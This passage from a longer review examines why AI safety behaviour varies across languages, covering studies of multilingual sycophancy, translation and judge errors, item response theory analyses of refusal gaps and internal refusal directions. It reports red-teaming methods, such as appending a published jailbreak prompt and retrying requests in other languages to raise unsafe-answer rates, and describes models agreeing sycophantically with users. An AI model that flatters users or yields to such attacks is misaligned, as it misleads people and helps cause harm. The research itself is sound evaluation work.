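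Besides refusal, safety training is supposed to teach models to avoid sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open models for sycophancy in 38 languages. Of these, 19 are high-resource and 14 are low-resource. The other five, which they call "zero-shot", include Khmer, Lao and Burmese and are almost absent from the data used to train assistants.

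For each of 4,950 prompts per language, the researchers prepared two answers, one agreeing with the user and one disagreeing or declining, and calculated which one the model gave the higher probability per token. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing answer was more probable by this measure. The models didn't write anything, so a model that writes poor Lao couldn't seem safe by producing nonsense, a problem that affects most of the tests above.

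All six models were more sycophantic in the zero-shot languages than in the high-resource ones. The gap ranged from 11.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 for Sarvam-M, an Indian model. Two models, Gemma 3 (0.8 points) and Sarvam-M (−1.0), showed hardly any gap between the high-resource and low-resource groups. Sarvam-M's developers trained it specifically for Indian languages, many of which are in the low-resource group. Its success in those languages and its failure in Lao and Khmer suggest that sycophancy depends on how much of a language a model was trained on, not how much text exists in that language.

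The study doesn't show that models get worse at detecting danger, though. Shah and colleagues divided their topics into neutral, controversial and safety-critical ones, such as illegal activities. For Qwen 2.5, the gap between high-resource and zero-shot languages was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 on safety-critical ones. The researchers treat the lack of extra protection on safety-critical topics as a safety failure. But the similar gaps also look a lot like a change in the criterion, a general readiness to agree largely regardless of content. To measure d′, the researchers would have needed to test whether models preferred agreement more often on prompts where agreeing is the right answer than on other prompts.

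Ignorance alone can't explain the highest agreement rates either. A model that understood nothing and picked at random would agree half the time, but several models agreed more than 70% of the time on safety-critical topics in zero-shot languages. A model can also assign one answer a higher probability regardless of the question. If polite agreement is more common than refusal in the little Lao text a model has seen, the model will tend to favor the agreeing answer. Comparing the probabilities of the two answers without the user's prompt would show how much of the effect this explains.

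### Chosen requests and ordinary faces

Psychologists who test face memory usually use photographs of ordinary people, so the error rate gives some indication of how people would do with other strangers. Red-teaming requests are not a representative sample of requests. Deng and colleagues, for example, took 300 of their 315 requests from a larger red-teaming collection, selecting for harmfulness. Comparing Olmo's 13.7% with the 0.82 standard deviations that Meissner and Brigham found for faces would therefore make no sense. Comparisons between languages are more reliable because each language gets the same requests, provided their selection doesn't favour one language.

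The test material may well favour English, because nearly all the requests were first written in English and many come from public collections that developers can train on. Wang and colleagues avoided the popular sets from OpenAI and Anthropic for this reason when they built XSafety. The second set that Neuwinger and colleagues used comes from the training portion of WildGuardMix, which is also one of the sources of Olmo's safety data, so Olmo may have been trained on some of those English requests. Its low English rate would then partly reflect memory of particular items, much as participants in a face test can remember a photograph rather than a face. Translating the requests removes that advantage, which makes the model look weaker in the other language.

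The gap between languages also depends on how hard testers try to get unsafe answers. Deng and colleagues repeated their test after adding a published jailbreak instruction, written in English, to every request. ChatGPT's unsafe-answer rate rose to 72% in English and averaged 81% in the other languages, and a language's resource level no longer made much difference. The gap between English and the rest also shrank on the z scale used for d′, from about 1.2 to 0.3, so rates near the ceiling don't fully explain the change. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that only 30% of datasets explicitly state that they contain adversarial examples, meaning inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards, so readers often can't tell how much pressure a benchmark applies.

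Attackers can also retry a request in another language. In Deng and colleagues' plain test, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to an average of 10.2% of requests in a single language, but 44.8% of requests got an unsafe answer in at least one of the nine languages. Small changes in wording have a similar effect. When Neuwinger and colleagues scored only one version of each template in their second set, they missed about half of the templates that could produce an unsafe answer. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds may be what matters to someone defending a model, but it is a poor guide to exposure because it rises with the number of languages tried, even if the model is equally safe in all of them.

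## Separating language from translation, prompts and judges

In a Bengali safety test, someone has to translate the request, the model has to understand it, and a judge, usually another language model, has to decide whether the answer is unsafe. A mistake at any of these steps changes the unsafe-answer rate, even if the model is equally willing to help with harm in Bengali and English. A higher rate in Bengali therefore doesn't by itself show that the model failed because it had seen too little Bengali.

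### How each step can distort the rate

A translation can leave out what makes a request harmful. One of the 315 requests that Deng and colleagues used asks how to "roofie" (drug) someone's drink. The Chinese version asks how to secretly drink someone else's drink, which gives a model little reason to refuse.

Poor comprehension can make a model look safer than it is, as it did for GPT-4 in Hmong. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave ten models harmful requests in seven languages, and each request included a web address to consult. In a separate check, they asked the models to write an English summary of each request's goal. The four smallest models got 99.2% of the goals right for requests in English, but between 10.0% and 48.4% for those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

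After fetching the web page, those small models gave harmful answers to 64.3% of the English requests and 52.7% of the requests in the other four languages. This drop is weak evidence of better safety, because refusals stayed at about 25% of all answers while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. Excluding requests for copyrighted text, the harmful rate fell only on requests that the models had not understood. Speech models have the same problem. In *RedVox* (2026), the safest of eight systems scored well partly because it misunderstood some requests and gave answers that were "safe by accident" (9.9%).

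Judges also make mistakes, and they may make different ones in different languages. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect:

measured rate = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

The catch rate is the share of unsafe answers that the judge calls unsafe, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe answers that it calls unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues apply the formula to comparisons between models, but it also works for comparisons between languages. A hypothetical model gives unsafe answers to 5% of requests in both English and Javanese. In English, the judge catches 95% of the unsafe answers and raises false alarms on 1% of the safe ones, so the measured rate is 5.7%. If it catches 80% in Javanese and raises false alarms on 8%, the measured rate there is 11.6%, about twice as high,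 even though the model behaves identically. The increase comes from false alarms, which have a large effect because there are far more safe answers to misjudge.

Researchers have some evidence that model judges get worse outside English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews earlier work and describes model judges as particularly inconsistent in low-resource languages. In a study by Nawal and colleagues, native speakers gave answers exactly the same score as the model judge 85% of the time in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. Judging errors can also make a model look safer than it is. Aziz and colleagues found that their judge misclassified answers as refusals more often than refusals as answers.

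### Borrowing a method from exams

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, by Max Zhang, Ameen Patel and two colleagues at Stanford, tries to pull some of these causes apart. It uses item response theory, a set of statistical methods for analysing exams. When a student gets a question wrong, an examiner wants to know whether the student is weak or the question is hard. Here the models are the students, the harmful requests are the questions, and a safe answer counts as correct:

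P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- θ is how safely the model answers in general.
- δ is how much that changes for this model in this language.
- β is how hard the request is to answer safely in English.
- γ is how much harder requests in general are in this language, for every model.
- τ is how much harder this particular request is in this language, beyond what γ already covers. It is the prompt-specific gap.
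- α is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.
- σ turns the result into a probability. It is 1/(1 + e^−x), so 0 becomes 50% and 3 becomes about 95%.

English is the reference language, so its δ, γ and τ are zero. The table uses an invented case with α = 2, θ = 1.2 and β = −0.3. For Swahili, δ is −0.3 and γ is 0.2.

| | θ + δ | β + γ + τ | P(safe) | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
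| English | 1.2 | −0.3 | 95% | 5% |
| Swahili, request with no gap of its own (τ = 0) | 0.9 | −0.1 | 88% | 12% |
| Swahili, request with a gap of its own (τ = 0.8) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 60% | 40% |

Most of the difference between the first and last rows comes from one request, which may just be badly translated. Those two rows alone therefore don't show that the model is eight times as dangerous in Swahili.

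The data alone can't separate γ from τ, because adding 0.5 to a language's γ and subtracting 0.5 from all its τ values leaves every prediction unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and assumed that their τ was close to zero and that most other gaps were small. To check the selection, they simulated data in which they knew which requests had gaps. When half the requests had gaps similar in size and direction to those estimated from the real data, 27% of the 40 selected requests had a gap, compared with about 50% for a random choice.

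The method did much worse when all the gaps made requests harder, which is what a general shortage of exposure might do. In that case, 60% of the requests it selected had a gap, more than chance would give. The estimates of γ and τ are therefore less reliable than the raw rates, which don't depend on these assumptions.

### Where English is the least safe language

Zhang and colleagues used the same 315 requests as Deng and colleagues, in the same ten languages. They tested 16 commercial models from five developers at up to four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. They ran every request ten times in each configuration, which produced about 1.9 million answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded the answers on a scale, and the researchers counted clear refusals, and refusals that gave only general information, as safe.

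In 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest unsafe-answer rate of all ten languages. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. Configurations of the same model are not independent evidence, but the proportion hardly changes when each model counts once (6 of 16).

Grok has by far the largest reversal. It gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The rates were 35.4% and 18.8% in the versions that answer without reasoning first, and 10.0% and 6.8% in the reasoning versions. Reasoning made Grok much safer, but it still gave more unsafe answers in English than in Bengali. DeepSeek's overall rates were only about 3%, so any differences between its languages were likely to be small.

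Answers in low-resource languages were also less consistent. Over the ten repeats, more requests in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili got a mixture of safe and unsafe answers, while English had the fewest. This would fit the exposure account if weak knowledge of a language left more requests near the threshold for refusing. But safer models also tended to be less consistent (r = .59), and Grok often failed on the same request every time. Inconsistency alone is therefore a poor sign of danger, but a test with one answer per request can misjudge a model more easily in Javanese than in English.

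The safety of an answer depends much less on the language of the request than on its content. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of predicting whether an answer would be safe. They scored each by the chance that it would rank a safe answer above an unsafe one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the prediction uses | Score |
|---|---|
| Language only | 0.53 |
| Model only | 0.70 |
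| Model and language | 0.71 |
| Request and language | 0.89 |
| The full equation | 0.94 |

The first score is low partly because Grok and GPT differ in opposite directions across languages, so their differences cancel out in the average. This cancellation can't explain why adding language to the model raises the score by only 0.01. The particular item matters more than the category it belongs to, as in face memory, where knowing the person mattered far more than sharing their race. A gap of ten percentage points still matters to the people it affects, but a test with different requests could easily hide or exaggerate it.

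### Could translation explain the results?

Native speakers rated 945 of the translations, in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 noticeably flawed. In Bengali, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", and a question about selling drugs to children had become one about selling medicine. The mistranslated car prompt apparently gave models little reason to refuse, yet only 43% of the answers to it counted as safe.

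Across all requests, however, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gap. Three of the four automatic quality measures correlated significantly with the gap, but only at about −.10, and the correlation with native speakers' ratings was −.01. Severe mistranslations mainly produced a few extreme cases. Zhang and colleagues also found practically no relationship between the gap and whether a translation needed more tokens than the English original (ρ = .01).

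These findings concern only τ, which describes why one Javanese request is harder than another. If nearly all the Javanese translations were slightly clumsy, or needed more tokens, the effect would appear in γ, the difficulty shared by the whole language. The 1% figure therefore doesn't rule out translation as a reason for a language's average disadvantage.

A few bad translations can also distort conclusions about which topics have the largest gaps. Zhang and colleagues report that large gaps cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons. Among the 100 largest gaps, those about theft had the highest average, 4.02. But at least seven of the 18 theft entries are the hot-wiring request in different languages. Without those seven, the theft average falls to about 2.1, near the bottom of the list. Some accurately translated requests also had large gaps, perhaps because they depended on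 American references (see "Dialects and culturally specific requests").

Translation is a weak explanation for Grok's reversal. If translation removed the harm from some requests, a model could look safer in Bengali, but GPT models received the same translations and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Similarly, a full crossover in face studies rules out difficult photographs as the explanation.

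### Could the judge or poor comprehension explain them?

Two of the researchers checked 300 of GPT-5.2's grades and agreed with it on whether an answer was safe 93.2% and 96.6% of the time. They had help from native speakers for Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and used Google Translate for the other languages. Claude and Gemini also graded 9,450 answers, and their grades mostly matched GPT-5.2's. The three judges disagreed more often on Javanese answers (16.0%) than on English ones (9.5%), so the quality of the grading may vary by language.

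Judge error could explain Grok's reversal only if the error were large. If Grok's true rate in Bengali were also 22.0%, GPT-5.2 would have had to miss at least 44% of the unsafe Bengali answers to report 12.3%. The human check can't rule this out, because it covered only 30 answers per language and few of those would have been unsafe. Better evidence comes from another 300 pairs of requests and answers, taken from configurations that were least safe in English. The researchers read these and found detailed help in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages, which matches the judge's grades.

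Short refusals also suggest that Grok understood the requests. To check, the researchers had a smaller GPT model look for signs of incomprehension, such as a reply about something unrelated. It found them in 2.2% of Grok's replies in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. Removing those replies changes the rates very little:

| Language | Unsafe answers | Incomprehension | Unsafe answers after correction |
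|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 0.6% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 4.0% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 1.8% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 0.7% | 12.5% |

This standard is easier to meet than Nawal and colleagues' because a reply that engaged with the topic counted as comprehension even if the model had missed an important detail. Asking Grok to restate each request in English would have been a stricter test. Still, misunderstood details would have to be very common to produce a gap of almost ten points, and they would not normally lead to a refusal.

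Differences in coherence may be a simpler explanation for other reversals. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that AfriqueQwen, a version of Qwen adapted for African languages, complied with harmful requests most notably in English. But the models in that study wrote much less coherently in the low-resource languages. AfriqueQwen may have looked more dangerous in English partly because it could write usable answers in English.

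### A second dataset

Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 3,080 items from XSafety, the ten-language set described in the previous section. Only four of its languages were also in the first test. They ran each item once and left out eight Gemini configurations because of technical errors. English was the least safe language in 22 of the remaining 53 configurations.

Almost as many configurations showed the reversal as before, but the mix of models changed. Eight GPT configurations now showed it, and eight of the 16 Grok configurations no longer did. This is good evidence that the reversal isn't limited to one set of requests or one developer. It is much weaker evidence that any given model is less safe in English, since half of Grok's configurations changed with the test. In the comparison by Neuwinger and colleagues, Gemma's results were just as unstable, while Llama did worse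 in English on both sets.

### What the reversal does to the exposure account

Less exposure to a language doesn't always mean a higher rate of unsafe answers. Grok's training data presumably contained far more English than Javanese, yet Grok gave more unsafe answers in English, and none of the checks eliminates the difference.

It is less clear what the reversal means for discrimination, because Zhang and colleagues tested only harmful requests. They interpret Grok's low θ as a lack of ability, but a high threshold for refusing would also produce a low θ, so Grok may just refuse more readily in Bengali.

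We can use d′ to work out how much more readily Grok would have to refuse in Bengali. If every answer that wasn't unsafe counts as a refusal, Grok refused 78.0% of harmful requests in English and 87.7% in Bengali. Suppose it also refused 5% of harmless requests in English. It would then have to refuse about 10% of them in Bengali for d′ to be equal in the two languages. For the exposure account to hold, the figure must be above 10%. If it were 5% or 6%, Grok would be better at telling harmful from harmless requests in Bengali than in English, and the account would fail.

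Nawal and colleagues included harmless requests, and their results favour the exposure account. They recorded whether a model fetched the web page, which needs no judge. Four commercial models (two Claude models, a Gemini and a GPT) fetched the page for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo. They fetched it for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo. If declining to fetch counts as a refusal, d′ falls from 1.98 in English to 1.05 in Igbo, and the criterion rises from 0.71 to 1.15. In Igbo, the models therefore distinguished harmful from harmless requests less well and needed more evidence of harm before declining.

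Mistranslation explains little of this. Across all ten models, Igbo requests raised the share of harmful fetches by 27.5 points, and by 23.3 points when the researchers kept only translations that passed their strictest check. Poor comprehension could explain more, because even the larger models misidentified some goals. The harmless requests were plain requests for a summary, which may be easier to recognise than a borderline question in a language the models handle poorly. None of the four models was Grok, so a loss of discrimination in Igbo and a reversal in Grok could both be real.

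### Whether English safety examples could explain the reversal

Grok's developers may have used many more safety examples in English than in other languages. If more examples made a model safer, English should have had the lowest rate. The English examples could explain the reversal only if they taught Grok to answer more.

That is possible, because developers also train models not to refuse too much. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the aim is to refuse requests with a clear intent to break the law "without over-refusing sensitive or controversial queries". xAI trained Grok 4.1 on examples of good answers to both harmless and harmful requests. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on both kinds to improve the boundary between them. If most of this training was in English, Grok could have learned a permissive boundary in English but kept a cruder,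 more cautious one in Bengali. It would then refuse more requests in Bengali, both harmful and harmless.

English safety examples could account for both Olmo's low unsafe-answer rate in English and Grok's high one, depending on what the examples taught. We therefore can't use safety exposure to predict either result unless we know the examples' language and content in advance. DeepSeek's model was less safe in English than in any of the other nine languages, including Chinese, Javanese and Swahili. As a Chinese company, DeepSeek may well have used many Chinese safety examples, which could explain why its model was safer in Chinese than in English. That would not by itself explain why the model was also safer in Javanese and Swahili.

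Developers haven't published the data needed to test the idea. The Grok 4.1 card gives no language shares for pretraining or safety training. Its refusal test covers English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian, but xAI reports a single rate for all six and doesn't test over-refusal by language. The card also corrects an error in earlier cards, which had reported results from the English prompts only. Zhang and colleagues also tested Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" and gives no language shares either.

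The answers that Zhang and colleagues collected could provide a first clue. A GPT model rated 45 of the 315 English requests as harmless or mostly harmless, including one about how to stop criminals from using a stolen credit card number. Researchers could check whether Grok refused those 45 more often in Bengali than in English. They would have to reread the answers, because the grading scale measured harm and had no category for a helpful answer to a harmless question. With only 45 requests, the check would detect only a large difference.

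Open models allow a better test, but Olmo's published data aren't enough without further training. Olmo's pretraining text and safety examples were both mainly English, so either kind of exposure would predict its low English rate. Researchers could train two copies of the same base model on the same borderline harmless requests with good answers, one copy in English and the other in Bengali. If safety exposure explains the reversal, each copy should become more willing to answer both harmless and harmful requests, mainly in the language of its examples.

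## Whether refusal is shared across languages inside the model

A model may use the same internal process to decide whether to refuse a harmful request in English and in Bengali, in which case its English safety training carries over, or it may use a separate process for each language. Refusal rates can't show which, because a model could reach the same answer in both languages through different processes. Researchers therefore examine the numbers a model computes while it reads a request.

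### Directions, angles and clusters

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. For every token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, which is the model's internal state at that point. These numbers locate the request in a space, much as a face network's numbers locate a photograph in face space. Researchers usually take the state at the end of the request, when the model has processed all of it but has not started its answer.

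The refusal direction is the difference between two averages:

r = mean state for harmful requests − mean state for harmless requests

The result is an arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one. Suppose a model's states had only two dimensions, and the English averages were (1, 2) for harmless requests and (4, 6) for harmful ones. The English arrow would be (3, 4), with a length of 5. If the Thai averages were (10, 0) and (11.5, 2), the Thai arrow would be (1.5, 2), which points the same way but is half as long.

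Cosine similarity measures the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Length does not affect it, so the English and Thai arrows have a cosine of 1 even though the Thai averages are much closer together.

A silhouette score measures how distinct two groups of points are. For each request, a is the average distance to the others in its own group and b is the average distance to those in the other group:

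s = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

The score for a language is the average of s over all its requests. It is close to 1 when the two groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when requests are barely farther from the other group than from their own.

A low silhouette score doesn't prove that the model confuses the groups, because differences in topic and wording also add to the distance between requests. If these differences put two requests 10 units apart on average, and harmfulness adds 4 units at right angles to them, requests from different groups are √(10² + 4²), or about 10.8, units apart. The silhouette score is then only .07, but a threshold along the refusal direction could still sort every request correctly.

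### Near-parallel directions in 14 languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence for sharing in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They machine-translated English requests into 13 languages and computed a refusal direction for each language, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The directions for different languages were nearly parallel in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Altering a model's internal states along one language's direction also changes how often it refuses in other languages, so the direction seems to help determine whether the model refuses.

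The method may exaggerate how similar the refusal directions are across languages. Before computing each language's direction, Wang and colleagues dropped the harmful requests that the model was unlikely to refuse in that language. The Yoruba direction therefore comes only from requests that the model was likely to refuse in Yoruba, and these may be the ones it represents most like their English versions.

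The harmful and harmless groups were also less distinct outside English. The table gives the silhouette score and the share of harmful requests each model complied with, for the five languages in which the researchers reported both.

| Language | Llama complied | Llama silhouette | Qwen complied | Qwen silhouette | Gemma complied | Gemma silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | .496 | 9.6% | .389 | 0.4% | .306 |
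| German | 3.5% | .218 | 13.5% | .241 | 1.4% | .288 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | .227 | 14.9% | .196 | 3.1% | .283 |
| Thai | 10.0% | .241 | 21.0% | .214 | 4.5% | .276 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | .317 | 74.0% | .288 | 56.6% | .230 |

Gemma complies with more harmful requests in exactly those languages where it separates them less well from harmless ones. Llama and Qwen don't fit this pattern. Both separate Yoruba requests better than German ones, yet comply with most of the harmful Yoruba requests. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the harmful Yoruba requests lying close together, which raises the separation score even though they are also close to the harmless ones. But the models may instead separate the Yoruba requests reasonably well and not act on the difference.

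### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only one of the 14 languages with very little text, so the evidence for a "universal" refusal direction came mostly from well-covered languages. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added three more low-resource languages and ran the same analysis on Qwen2.5-14B.

| Language | Resource class | Complied | Silhouette |
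|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | .356 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | .169 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | .085 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | .065 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | .046 |

A score of .356 means roughly that an English request is 55% further from the other group than from its own. In Bashkir the difference is about 5%. Only the Belarusian direction was close to parallel with the English one. The Bashkir direction was almost at a right angle to the English one, with a cosine of about −.01.

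That comparison used layer 30, where Ivanova had found the most effective English direction. The Bashkir direction resembled the English one most in layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction in layers 20 to 25. Both languages therefore share some signal with English, but at a different stage of processing. A signal that appears too late or fades too early may not reach whatever part of the model starts a refusal.

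The compliance figures probably overstate the danger, because they count every reply that isn't a refusal. In Belarusian, the compliance rate was 24.7%, but the rate of successful attacks was about 16%. Translation is another weak point, because Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, which helps least with Bashkir. Bad translations would lower both refusal and separation.

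Scores from different models are also hard to compare. Yoruba scored .288 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and .085 in the 14-billion-parameter one, although the larger model complied less often. The order of languages within one model is more informative than any single score.

### Does a well-covered relative help?

Belarusian did far better than the other three languages. This seems to fit the prediction that a well-covered relative protects a language, since Belarusian is close to Russian. But Belarusian is also in a higher resource class than the other three, so the amount of text in Belarusian itself could explain the result just as well.

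Tajik and Bashkir make a fairer comparison because they are in the same class. Tajik and Persian speakers can largely understand each other, while Bashkir is a Turkic language linked to Russian mostly through loanwords. Yet the model complied slightly more often in Tajik, and the silhouette scores are nearly the same. The difference in script may be the reason. Tajik is written in the Cyrillic alphabet and Persian in the Arabic one, so Tajik text shares almost no tokens with the Persian text a model was trained on. Rewriting the Tajik requests in Persian script would show whether this is what keeps Persian training data from helping in Tajik.

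Unsafe-answer rates from *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* don't support the prediction either. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 33.7% of harmful requests in Slovenian, 34.6% in Latvian and 15.4% in Lithuanian. Slovenian has several large Slavic relatives, including Polish, where the rate was 2.3%, while Latvian and Lithuanian have no close relatives except each other. Models generated the requests separately in each language, so differences between the requests could account for some of the variation. Still, these rates and the Tajik case make the gap between Galician and Basque look less like a general rule.

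### Four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, by Abigail Oppong, P Sam Sahil and colleagues, makes the strongest case against sharing. They tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi, and measured how much of the English refusal signal survived:

retained share = cosine × (length of the other language's arrow / length of the English arrow)

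The retained share is a stricter measure than cosine alone, because a short arrow lowers it even if the arrow points in the same direction as the English one. For Swahili in Llama, the cosine was .46 and the Swahili arrow was about 59% as long as the English one, so the retained share was 27%. A negative share means that harmful requests scored lower on the English direction, on average, than harmless ones.

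Native speakers made two versions of each harmful request. They corrected a machine translation, then localized it by rewriting it with references and phrasing natural to their own community. Each cell gives the retained share for the translated version, then for the localized one.

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% / 1.9% | −0.6% / −2.9% | −7.4% / −7.7% | 3.7% / 2.4% |
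| Llama | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | 5.8% / 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% / 0.5% | 1.0% / −2.2% | −1.1% / −2.3% | 8.6% / 6.6% |

Every share is below 10% except Swahili's in Llama, and half of the translated versions have a negative share. The amount of Swahili text in the world doesn't easily explain the exception, since Swahili did badly in the other two models. Llama's training may have included more Swahili text, but a single exception among 12 pairings could have other causes.

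Localizing the requests lowered the retained share in ten of the 12 pairings, but never by more than about three points. Changing the language made a far larger difference than changing the references. Oppong and colleagues also report cosines of .95 to .996 between the translated and localized directions. These values are weaker evidence of similarity than they look, because the researchers subtracted the same harmless average from both. Anything that set the harmless requests apart, such as their style, would make the two directions more alike. Each localized request also kept much of the wording of its translated counterpart.

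Poor comprehension could account for part of the loss. Native speakers who read the models' answers found repetition, switches into other languages and, in Amharic, corrupted script. But poor comprehension can't account for all of the loss, because Mistral understood at least one harmful request in Swahili and complied with a fluent, grammatical answer.

### Crowding, and requests that look alike

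The harmful Yoruba requests form a compact cluster, much as unfamiliar kinds of faces do in face space. But safety depends on whether harmful requests lie close to harmless ones.

Aziz and colleagues found little crowding of that kind. They scored requests in 23 languages along a direction computed from ten high-resource ones, then calculated the AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one. The AUC would be .5 by guessing. It was above .85 for most languages and far above chance for the lowest. Yet the models refused 43.9% of harmful requests in low-resource languages, compared with 87.9% in high-resource ones.

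A stricter threshold for refusing would explain only part of such a gap. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals did not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If its internal scores had an AUC of .85 (a d′ of about 1.5), a threshold that refused 5.4% of harmless requests should also have refused about 44% of harmful ones. Some information about harm seems to exist inside the model without affecting its behaviour. This differs from both a loss of discrimination and a shift in the criterion, and it has no obvious parallel in how people perform on face-memory tests.

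These results conflict with those of Oppong and colleagues. A retained share of −7.4% for Amharic in Llama means that harmful requests scored lower than harmless ones, which normally gives an AUC below .5. The two teams used different requests and took Llama's states from different layers (10 and 16). One direction came from ten languages and the other from English alone. Any of these differences could matter. Because the results can depend so much on the layer and material used, neither is a reliable measure of how well the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in Amharic.

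The choice of harmless requests may matter most. The usual harmful examples are blunt demands, while the harmless ones are everyday instructions from a general collection, so a model could separate them without a fine grasp of either. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, showed that the length of a request alone gives an AUC of .69 on such a set. They compared it with XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), along with truly harmful counterparts. Length gives only .53 there. (The paper's description of its method calls the harmful counterparts safe, apparently by mistake.)

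For both sets, they trained a simple classifier on a model's English states and applied it to nine other languages. The table shows results for seven of the ten languages for Qwen2.5 7B. The last column converts the AUC for look-alike requests to d′, assuming equally wide bell curves.

| Language | AUC, easy requests | AUC, look-alike requests | d′, look-alike requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | .997 | 3.9 |
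| French | 1.000 | .993 | 3.5 |
| Mandarin | .999 | .964 | 2.5 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | .931 | 2.1 |
| Telugu | .998 | .791 | 1.1 |
| Swahili | .991 | .786 | 1.1 |
| Amharic | .977 | .561 | 0.2 |

There is almost no gap between languages on easy requests. On look-alike requests, discrimination is generally worse in languages with fewer resources, and in Amharic it is close to chance. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, gave similar results. The exposure account predicts this pattern, including that a gap can stay hidden until the items are hard to tell apart. Of these internal measurements, this one supports the account best.

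The classifier was trained only on English, so its failure in Amharic shows that the English distinction doesn't carry over. The model might still draw the distinction differently in Amharic, and a classifier trained on its Amharic states could detect that.

The other worry is translation, because many XSTest requests depend on English words with two meanings. If the Amharic for "kill" applies only to living things, a question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a snake. Balani and Panda checked quality by translating the requests back into English, but the Amharic word would come back as "kill", so the check would miss the error. Their other control is more convincing. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had almost identical scores on the back-translation check, yet the AUC fell by .208 in Telugu and by only .039 in Arabic and .019 in Vietnamese.

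Tokenization may contribute too. Qwen uses about eight tokens per English word in Telugu and five in Amharic. Once the researchers accounted for this, resource level no longer reliably predicted the drop. But Hindi also uses about five, and its drop was far smaller than Amharic's. With only nine languages, it is hard to say how much each factor matters.

### Shared concepts and safety neurons

Models share much of their internal processing between languages on tasks unrelated to safety. In 2025 Anthropic examined how Claude answers when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, looking for features, which are patterns in the model's internal states that correspond to recognisable ideas. The same features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages, and the model then expressed the resulting idea of largeness in the language of the question.

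Some of this sharing may come from the languages themselves. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models each trained on a single language. Their internal arrangements of sentences with the same meaning grew more alike as the training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. People write about much the same world in every language, and a model apparently needs enough text to learn the structure these languages have in common. Sharing would then depend on exposure rather than substitute for it.

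Sharing across languages may also depend on script and grammar. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) followed BLOOM, a multilingual model, through its training and counted the features that languages shared for subject-verb agreement. The overlap was much larger after 341 billion tokens than after 55 billion, although the model did the task about equally well at both points. The overlap grew most for languages written in the Latin alphabet. Many of the features Hindi shared with the other languages were for punctuation and brackets.

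In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B that serve safety in more than one language. They ranked small units, which they call neurons, by how much each contributed to processing harmful requests, then excluded those that contributed just as much to processing ordinary requests. Fewer than 0.3% of the neurons served safety in both English and another language. Languages that shared more of these neurons with English had lower rates of unsafe answers. *Who Bridges Safety?* found the same relationship for chains of neurons running through several layers.

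The total number of safety neurons in each language could also explain this result, even if other languages don't get their safety from English. Languages with more safety neurons of any kind were also safer, and a language with more of them will usually share more with English simply because it has more to share. To show that sharing matters, the researchers would need to compare languages with equal totals and different overlaps. The two papers also have authors in common, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

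### Whether larger models share more

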